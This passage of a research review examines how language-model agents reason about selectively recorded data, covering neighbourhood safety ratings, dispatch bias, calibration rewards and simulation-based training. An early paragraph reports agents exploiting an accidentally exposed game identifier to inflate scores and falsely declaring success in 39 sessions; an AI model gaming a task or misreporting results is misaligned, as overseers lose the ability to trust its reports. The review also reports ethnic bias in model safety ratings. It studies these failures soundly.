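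The gap in survival rates makes the agents look somewhat worse than they were. The researchers calculated the best designs from the hidden rules of the game, whereas the agents had to learn from small, noisy samples. If an agent flies 20 drones at a time and 70% survive on average, chance alone typically moves the survival rate by about ten percentage points, so even an agent with perfect statistical judgement would sometimes choose the wrong design.

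The agents' written explanations are stronger evidence of a weakness. Each agent submitted a short report on why its design should work, but only 5% to 7% of sessions earned any credit for causal reasoning. Agents that reached a good survival rate rarely explained it correctly, which suggests that they had found the design by trial and error. Agents also explored too few designs and abandoned correct settings they had already found. A larger reasoning budget did not consistently improve results.

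Some agents recovered the hidden scenario from an identifier that the game had accidentally exposed, which raised survival by 18.5 points on average until the researchers fixed the flaw. In 39 sessions, agents declared success although the measured survival rate was well below the winning threshold. An institution that lets an agent design its own checks would therefore need to compare the agent's report with the raw results.

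These results are consistent with Zhang and Coston's. Language models can often apply the right method when a user describes how the data arose, but they are much less reliable when they have to discover how it arose themselves. Opus 4.5 is older than all five models in Zhang and Coston's newer group, so the best current agents may do better at this game. The published averages also combine the effect of selection with that of the game's other difficulties, so they don't show how much of the shortfall came from seeing damage only on survivors.

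### Neighbourhoods rated from memory

People also ask language models about places without supplying any data, for example when choosing where to rent or walk. The answers then depend on what the model learned in training. In August 2026, Nguyen and Lin asked seven models to rate, from 1 to 10, how safe it was to walk alone at night in 186 neighbourhoods of Chicago and Los Angeles (*Is Your Neighborhood Safe?*, 2026). Six of the models were from 2024, and the newest was DeepSeek V4.

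In Chicago, all seven models gave lower ratings to neighbourhoods with more recorded violence, with correlations between −0.38 and −0.80. This relationship depended mostly on the neighbourhood's name. When the researchers gave only the latitude and longitude, six of the models rated nearly every Chicago neighbourhood the same. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed when the researchers described Chicago neighbourhoods as being in Los Angeles, and vice versa.

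If the models had simply learned the habits of the police, their ratings should correlate more strongly with offences whose counts depend most on where officers patrol, such as drug possession and trespassing, than with homicide. Nguyen and Lin therefore checked whether, among neighbourhoods with similar homicide rates, those with more of these officer-initiated offences received lower ratings.

In Chicago, all seven models' ratings fell as homicide rose, even after an adjustment for officer-initiated offences. The ratings showed no consistent relationship with officer-initiated offences after an adjustment for homicide. The effects of the two rates are hard to separate in Chicago, where their correlation is 0.89. In Los Angeles the correlation is only 0.18, and the two models tested there gave a similar result. However, the Los Angeles data omit drug and vice offences, which leaves few officer-initiated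 offences to compare.

This is moderate evidence against the idea that language models get their ideas about which places are dangerous from arrest files. The models learn from text, and people presumably write more about killings than about trespassing. News coverage is also selective, but Nguyen and Lin measured only how often a neighbourhood's name appeared in a large collection of training text, not what the text said about it. That frequency did not explain the ratings.

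In Los Angeles, the models also gave lower safety ratings to neighbourhoods with more Hispanic residents, even after accounting for recorded crime and income. GPT-4o-mini rated a neighbourhood that was 78% Hispanic as 1.14 points less safe than one that was 11% Hispanic with the same crime rate and average income. For DeepSeek V4, the gap was 1.35 points. When the researchers matched 28 pairs of neighbourhoods by crime rate, all seven models gave lower average ratings to the more Hispanic ones. In Chicago, the Black share of the population and the crime rate rise together so closely that the study couldn't separate their effects.

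Recorded violence is an imperfect standard for judging these ratings. If victims in heavily Hispanic neighbourhoods report a smaller share of crimes, as the Presley Center's evidence on noncitizens might suggest, those neighbourhoods are more dangerous than the records show, and part of the penalty could reflect real risk. But underreporting is unlikely to explain the whole penalty, because it would have to be enormous. GPT-4o-mini's 1.14-point penalty was about as large as the difference that crime alone made between its ratings of the city's safest and most dangerous neighbourhoods.

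Nguyen and Lin told GPT-4o-mini how each neighbourhood's crime rate ranked within its city, but this didn't remove the penalty. In Chicago, the correlation between the effect of the name and the Black share of the population weakened from −0.50 to −0.33, while in Los Angeles the correlation for the Hispanic share strengthened from −0.59 to −0.68. An agent may therefore keep relying on associations from its training even when a user supplies a relevant statistic, though this experiment used only one small and fairly old model.

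The penalty also tended to be larger in models that knew the cities better. Across seven models, only one of the four correlations behind this finding was statistically significant, so it is too early to conclude that more capable models will be more biased.

### Sorting emergency calls

What a model has learned about people can influence which events the police record. Some American call centres already use AI to sort non-emergency calls, according to *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). In May 2026, the study tested 11 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2, on invented emergency calls. Each model had to assign each call one of five priority levels, from no police response to an immediate specialised one.

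The researchers wrote the calls in pairs that differed in one detail. In one pair, a caller reported an intoxicated man harassing people outside a bar, and only one version included the detail that he was Black. Such details affected the priority mainly when the seriousness of the incident was unclear from the call, and made little difference when the facts clearly called for a particular response, as in a stabbing.

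The changes did not always follow the stereotype. Race had more influence in English, and gender had more in Mandarin Chinese. The study's 19,800 responses came from only 15 pairs of calls, repeated with different opening and closing phrases, so its estimates may depend on which incidents the researchers chose.

If a model did give higher priority to unclear calls about Black suspects, officers would reach more of those incidents in time to make a report or an arrest. The resulting gap in reports and arrests would then appear in the files as a difference between the suspects. An agent that later learned from the files could not detect that another model had helped create the gap.

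### Arrest tables as the right answers

Developers improve models partly by testing them on benchmarks, which can use selected records as the correct answers. Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2025), in *Epidemiology of Large Language Models*, tested whether language models know basic facts about the American population. They took the correct answers from ten datasets, including surveys of health, income and drug use. For crime, they used the FBI's arrest statistics, which they describe as showing "crime rates by race and sex".

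The score for each task compares the model's answers with the table:

score = 100 × (1 − model's distance from the table ÷ distance of an even guess from the table)

The minimum score is zero. Suppose members of a group commit 15% of offences of one type but make up 30% of the people arrested for them. A model that answers 30% matches the table and scores 100. A model that answers 15% is off by 15 points, three-quarters of the 20-point error from guessing 50%, so it scores 25. The benchmark would therefore rate a model that gives the group's true share of offences far below one that gives its share of arrests.

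Arrest records can overstate or understate a racial group's share of offences. If Black and white offenders committed the same number of violent offences, white people would make up about 55% of those arrested, at the arrest rates Fogliato and colleagues estimated. For drug offences, arrest records overstate Black people's share instead.

Whether the FBI table is the right standard depends on the wording of the benchmark's questions. The table counts arrests, so it gives the right answer to a question about the race of people arrested for robbery, but not necessarily to one about the race of people who committed it. The May 2025 version by Plečko and colleagues lists the two tasks as "Sex by Crime Type" and "Race by Crime Type". It prints sample questions about college degrees and occupations but not the ones about crime.

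The models in that version included Llama 3, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, all of which newer models have since replaced. The best averaged only 28 out of 100 on the simpler tasks, but the FBI tasks were among the models' best. Plečko and colleagues suggest that the models may have seen the published tables in training. If so, a high score would show that a model remembered the FBI's figures, which is useful knowledge about arrests but little evidence that the model understands crime.

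*LLM Bias Evaluation* (2024) compared the sex, race and age of the people in four language models' crime scenarios with FBI data on six types of crime, and treated the differences as bias. It says the FBI data reflect "real-world crime patterns". Training a model to do well on this measure would bring its scenarios closer to the FBI's figures, whether or not those figures matched the people who commit the crimes.

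Both studies could avoid the problem by stating which population their figures describe. The drug-use questions by Plečko and colleagues come close, because they ask whether a person has ever used marijuana, and the answers come from a survey that doesn't depend on the police.

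## Training models to represent uncertainty about selection

The newest language models usually account for decision dependency when a user describes how the records arose, but often fail to do so without that description. Training might reduce the need for such prompting, but developers would first have to decide what counts as a good answer.

If police files list 40 offences in district A and 20 in district B, a good agent would forecast the average number of entries per year with a narrow range. It would give a much wider range for the number of offences committed, such as 80 to 200 in A and 40 to 100 in B, and state its assumption that the police record between 20% and 50% of offences. Ten more years of files should narrow the range for entries but barely change the range for offences, which a survey of victims should narrow. An agent that hedges about everything also fails, because it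 will be as unsure about murders, nearly all of which reach the police, as about thefts.

### Rewarding calibration

An obvious approach is to reward a model for stating accurate probabilities. Developers commonly train models to reason by giving them a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a confident guess costs nothing. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* along with its answer, and changed the reward to

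reward = c − (q − c)²

where *c* is 1 if the answer matches the answer key and 0 if it doesn't. If an answer has a probability *p* of matching, the average reward is highest at q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to match and stating its actual chance of matching.

A logarithmic penalty could cause training to favour wrong answers. An answer with a 50% chance of being correct would earn −0.19 on average if the model reported 50% confidence, while an answer certain to be wrong would earn 0 if the model reported zero confidence.

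Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions that require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of these paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. Calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, was 37 percentage points after ordinary training and 3 after training with the new reward. Accuracy was about the same with both methods. The improvement was smaller on six other sets of questions, where the error was 21 points with the new reward, compared with 46 after ordinary training and 40 before any training.

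The researchers still had the right answers because they had removed the paragraphs themselves, but a police force doesn't have them. Suppose a developer trains a model to predict whether each resident of district A was a victim of an offence, using the district's files as the answer key. The answer "no" matches the files for 96% of residents but is true for only 90%. Stating 96% confidence earns the model an average reward of 0.9216, while stating the true 90% earns 0.9180. Training will therefore push the model towards 96%, and more police records will only bring it closer to that figure.

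*Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) notes that calibration has no meaning until somebody specifies the event, the available information and the population. Here 96% is the calibrated probability that a resident has no entry. The same scoring rule would give the highest expected reward to an answer of 90% if the correct answers came from a reliable survey of victims, so the rule isn't at fault. But training takes thousands of examples, and few institutions have that many unselected measurements.

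### Putting selection into simulated data

In a simulation, the developer knows the truth because the program generated it. *Overcoming Selection Bias in Statistical Studies With Amortized Bayesian Inference* (Arruda, Chervet and colleagues, 2026) uses this knowledge to train neural networks on selected data. Its algorithm repeats four steps thousands of times.

1. Draw a value for the unknown quantity, such as the share of a city's residents who have been infected, from a range that seems plausible in advance.
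2. Simulate a whole population with that value.
3. Apply the selection process and delete whatever it would leave out.
4. Train the network to recover the original value from the data that remain.

The trained network takes a real dataset and returns a probability distribution for the unknown quantity. Unlike Heckman's correction, which needs a formula for selection, this method needs only a program that can simulate it. The underlying idea was already well established. Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025), in *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, entirely on simulated datasets. On real data, the transformers produced distributions very similar to those from a standard, much slower statistical method.

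Arruda and colleagues first applied their method to a study of coronavirus antibodies in Munich. The participants didn't match the city's population, and more of their test results were missing in later rounds. They trained the network on 10,000 simulated versions of the study, each with 5,577 people. On 1,000 new simulations, it was more accurate than the raw figures or inverse-probability weighting.

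In the real study, the methods broadly agreed for the first two of the five rounds. In the third, the network's median estimate of the share infected was 5.96%, compared with 6.70% from weighting, and in the fifth it was 11.73%, compared with 11.19%. Nobody knows the true shares, so these differences don't show which method was right. The weighting also left out everyone without a test result, so a more careful version might have come closer to the network's estimates. The simulation assumed that, among people with the same age, sex and other recorded characteristics, whether a result was missing didn't depend on infection. If infected people avoided the test, the network wouldn't have corrected for that either.

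The second application, a harder test of selection, uses the Framingham Heart Study in Massachusetts. The study checks participants for dementia at occasional visits, so someone who develops dementia and dies before the next visit may have no diagnosis on file. Arruda and colleagues trained one network on simulated histories with these gaps and another on complete histories. On new simulations with gaps, the first network recovered the rates of dementia and death about as accurately as a network could from complete data. The second was much less accurate, especially for the rate of death without dementia. On the real data, the first network's death rates agreed well with those from a statistical model designed for this problem, while the second network's were too low.

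### What the checks can detect

The researchers check their networks in two ways. First, they simulate datasets from known values and see where each true value falls within the network's distribution. If the network is calibrated, the true values should fall in every percentile equally often. Second, they train a classifier to tell whether a dataset is paired with the values that generated it or with values the network inferred. Accuracy near 50% means that the classifier can't tell the two apart.

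The classifier can also be applied to real data. In the Framingham study, it scored about 65% for the network trained with gaps, which was not statistically different from chance, and close to 100% for the network trained on complete histories, so it detected a serious mistake about selection. The test is crude, though. When it was applied to households that joined a study because a child had tested positive for the coronavirus, the classifier scored 77%, and even that was not statistically significant. The significance test compares each result with only ten classifiers trained on shuffled labels.

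Arruda and colleagues acknowledge that the method depends on the simulated selection process, but argue that the classifier can detect a wrong one. It can do so only if the mistake changes what the records look like. A version of the method for districts A and B shows the problem.

For each simulated pair of districts, a program draws the average number of offences in each from a very wide range, evenly on a logarithmic scale. It also draws a separate recording probability for each district, between 20% and 50%, and deletes the unrecorded offences. Given 40 recorded offences in district A and 20 in district B, a network that learned perfectly from this program would give a 95% range of roughly 0.8 to 4.9 for the ratio of A's crime to B's. After a century of similar records, the range would still be about 1 to 4.

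If one line of the program were changed so that both districts shared the same recording probability, the network's range after a century would be 1.9 to 2.1, far from the true ratio of one. The classifier would have nothing to detect, because either program could easily have produced these files.

The first program is better but still depends on the designer's choices. After a century of files, it gives only about a 3% probability that A has no more crime than B, mostly because it treats every recording probability between 20% and 50% as equally likely. The files can't confirm that assumption, so an agent should report it along with the probability, or report how the range changes under other assumptions.

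### Networks that learn from many simulated worlds

Training a model on many kinds of simulated selection processes might help it handle unfamiliar ones. In *Shaping the Prior*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) added several kinds of missing data, hidden common causes and misleading patterns to the simulated tables used to train a general prediction model, without changing the network or the amount of computation. Accuracy on real tables improved, mostly where the data were irregular. But these tests scored predictions of labels already in the tables, so they don't show whether the model could estimate events that nobody recorded.

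Feitelberg, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *One Pipeline, Many Transformers*, had less success with mixing. They trained networks to fill gaps in tables, using about 1.2 million simulated tables for each network, and tested them by hiding known values in 42 real datasets. Networks trained on one pattern of gaps beat 14 existing methods on that pattern. When they mixed three patterns in training, the network concentrated on one and did worse overall. When they trained a network on one pattern after another, it lost what it had learned about the earlier ones. The most robust version was trained only on gaps placed at random.

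Arruda and colleagues trained a single network on three rules for enrolling households, but they gave the network the rule that applied to each dataset. The two tasks are too different for a firm comparison. Still, it makes sense that a network would need that information. Feitelberg and colleagues point out that observed data generally can't show whether gaps depend on the missing values themselves.

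Melnychuk, Javurek and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference*, prove that an ideal prior-data fitted network gives the best estimates on average across the simulated worlds. Its estimates may still approach the truth slowly in any one world. They propose training corrections that speed this up. Their example with missing outcomes assumes that the recorded facts explain the gaps and that every kind of case has some chance of being observed, so faster learning wouldn't help where those assumptions are false.

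Simulation is therefore a good way to teach a model to keep its ranges wide under selection processes that a designer has thought of. With an unfamiliar process, the network will probably give a precise but wrong answer, and the classifier will flag the records only if they look unusual.

### Learning which sources to trust

Another approach is to teach a model that some sources deserve more weight than others. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov et al. (2023) tested whether ordinary training can do this. They gave famous people meaningless aliases and trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model on statements linking each alias to a person. Each statement began with one of two random strings, which labelled its source. Statements from one source were always consistent with the answers to questions in the training data, and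 statements from the other never were.

The researchers then trained the model on new statements from both sources, without questions. The model later answered questions about the new aliases better if the statement had come from the reliable source. The difference was small but statistically significant, and it was greater in larger models. However, when the researchers asked directly for the name behind an alias, the model did even better on statements from a source it had never seen. They couldn't explain this result, which suggests that a model may not be cautious about an unfamiliar source.

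*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) found that the apparent credibility of training documents had little effect on how firmly a model adopted a false claim. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on 40,000 artificial documents supporting a claim such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F. Attributing the claim to well-known institutions, invented ones or none at all made no difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language made the model adopt the claim less firmly on some tests. Whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim directly mattered more.

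These findings are compatible. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' model could learn from experience that one source predicted the right answers, while Slocum and colleagues' model saw only credible-sounding names in documents that all agreed. Institutional records are more like those documents, since a large archive can be highly consistent about the events it includes and still omit most others.

Learning which sources are reliable also doesn't teach a model whether entries are missing. All 20 entries in district B's files are true, so a model that trusts sources with a record of accuracy would trust the files completely. To learn about completeness, it would need to train on questions whose answers come from outside the archive, such as how many residents said in a survey that they had been victims. Even then, it would not have trained on such questions about a new archive.

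A model that can recognise an unreliable source may still repeat its claims. Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025), in *The SMeL Test*, gave models a document from an unreliable source, such as a fictional story, and told them not to answer unless they had trustworthy information. Every model repeated the document's claim more than 35% of the time, although all of them could identify the more reliable sources. Models that reasoned before answering did better. Newer models have since replaced all of those tested, but Zhang and Coston's 2026 results show a similar gap between recognising a problem and acting on it.

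Developers could also train a model on written descriptions of how institutions keep records, but the model might not recall them when they are relevant. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) trained GPT-4o on descriptions of three fictional chatbots and then showed it examples of their replies. GPT-4o could name the chatbot that always answered in German but struggled with the other two. A model that has read that district B's police record few thefts might likewise fail to connect this with a table of B's thefts.

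### Counting each observation once

One assault can lead to an emergency call, a police report, a news story and a higher risk score. An agent that finds all four may treat them as separate evidence, although the last three derive from the call. Suppose a witness is right 80% of the time and both answers were equally likely beforehand. One report makes the odds four to one. If an agent mistakes two copies of that report for independent reports, it will multiply the odds by four three times and arrive at 64 to one, or about 98%, when the probability is still 80%.

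Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, trained two small language models not to treat copied reports as new evidence. Each example included the source's past accuracy and stated whether a report was a new observation or a copy of an earlier one. The training penalised a model if its answer changed after a copy. It also required a new observation to change the log-odds by the same amount however many copies had come before.

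After eight rounds of copies, models trained only on the correct probabilities had drifted by about one unit of log-odds, enough to turn 80% into 92%. The new method cut this drift by 91% in one model and 89% in the other. It also reduced the error in their response to new observations by 41% and 44%. The models still responded to reports that declared a new measurement, so they hadn't just learned to ignore all reports. But the new method used more versions of each example, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training material.

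The improvement held for unfamiliar subjects and longer chains of copies. But Huang and colleagues supplied the history of each report and assumed it was correct, while police and hospital files often don't show where an entry came from. Their examples were also artificial questions with two possible answers.

A city would also need to distinguish copies of a report from separate reports of the same event. Five New Yorkers' calls about the same fallen tree are useful evidence of how quickly people report, but when one call appears in five databases, the extra entries provide no information about residents' habits.

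Huang and colleagues also simulated a feedback loop in which a model's confidence determined how many copies of its own answer it received. Their training reduced the resulting drift and errors by 65% to 91%. Police patrols create a different kind of loop. If a forecast sends officers to a district and they find a real offence, the entry is a new observation rather than a copy, but the patrol made the offence more likely to be recorded. An agent could correct for this only if the entry also stated why the officers were there. Even a history of every existing entry would not reveal the offences that were never recorded.

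### Teaching agents to ask

An agent can also ask the user how the data arose, since the newest models usually need only a plain description of that process. Zhang and Coston propose guidelines for writing requests and for checking the target, method and assumptions in the response, but they haven't tested whether the guidelines improve analysts' work.

Training an agent to ask requires a way to score the result. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025), a test of causal reasoning, offers a partial template. In one set of tasks, two unrelated diseases both send people to hospital. Suppose 10% of people have each disease, and the hospital admits half of those with at least one and 5% of everyone else. Among its patients, 10% of those with the first disease also have the second, compared with 53% of those without the first, so the first disease appears to protect people from the second. A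 model gets full marks if it explains how admission created this pattern, states the assumption that the diseases are independent, proposes a valid correction and concludes that there is probably no real link.

Training only on tasks where selection distorts the answer could teach a model to always attribute patterns in the records to selection. It would also need tasks where selection is harmless, such as predicting how many beds a hospital's current mix of patients will fill. The reward could include a small penalty for each question or survey. Ordering a survey of crime victims would then lower the reward of an agent forecasting how many police reports will be filed next year, but might raise the reward of an agent deciding where to send patrols.

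Asking staff is the most likely of these approaches to work when the selection process is unfamiliar. The agent can ask about almost any archive who can create an entry, who can close a case without one and whether officials acted on earlier forecasts. But staff may not know the answers. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* points out that many data tools return only the first page of results, with no indication of what was left out, and that a stronger model can't supply a fact that the tool omits. If nobody has ever measured how many burglaries go unreported, the agent has to recommend a survey or random checks, or leave its range wide.

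No published study appears to train a general language-model agent on this whole skill. The simulation-based networks handle selection but not ordinary conversation, Huang and colleagues' models track only where reports come from, and Zhang and Coston tested existing models without training them. Developers could combine these methods by generating case files from many simulated institutions, letting an agent ask questions and buy measurements, and scoring its probabilities against the simulated truth. It is unknown whether the skill would carry over to real archives.

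### A test with paired records

Researchers could test whether an agent represents uncertainty about selection by using real records that can be paired with unselected measurements, such as police files with victim surveys, ordinary tax audits with random ones, or city complaints with scheduled inspections. At first, the agent would see only the institution's own records. It would have to forecast the next year's entries, give a 90% range for the actual number of events, and say which outside measurement would narrow that range most.

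A standard scoring rule for a 90% range is

score = width of the range + 20 × distance from the range to the truth

where the distance is zero if the range contains the truth, and lower scores are better. In district B, the police list 2% of residents as victims and the true share is 10%. An agent that takes the files at face value might give a range of 1.3% to 2.7%, which scores 147. The assumption-free range of 2% to 100% scores 98. An agent that correctly judges that the police record between 20% and 50% of offences will answer 4% to 10% and score 6. The rule therefore penalises false precision most, but it also rewards an agent for finding good grounds to narrow its range.

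The researchers would then change one part of the task at a time.

| Change | Range for the average number of entries | Range for events |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as many years of files | Much narrower | Almost the same |
| A description of who reports events and who records them | Almost the same | Moves or narrows if the description is informative |
| Results of a large random survey | Almost the same | Much narrower |
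| An archive known to be nearly complete | Narrow | Nearly as narrow |

To test how well an agent estimates its uncertainty under an unfamiliar selection process, developers could train it on police and tax data and test it on New York's complaints about streets and rats. About 90 of every 100 of its 90% ranges should contain the true value. The test would need many institutions, not just many neighbourhoods, because neighbourhoods in one city share many of the same reporting habits and officials, and a single wrong assumption could make most of the ranges miss.

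The outside measurements would have their own errors, and scores should allow for them. Scheduled inspections of streets are probably a better standard than surveys about sexual assault, whose results depend heavily on the questionnaire. Researchers would also have to prevent the agent from answering from memory of published results, for example by collecting its answers before the results exist. The US Bureau of Justice Statistics plans to publish its final victimisation report for 2025 in 2027, so an agent could give a range now for the share of each type of crime that victims reported to the police.
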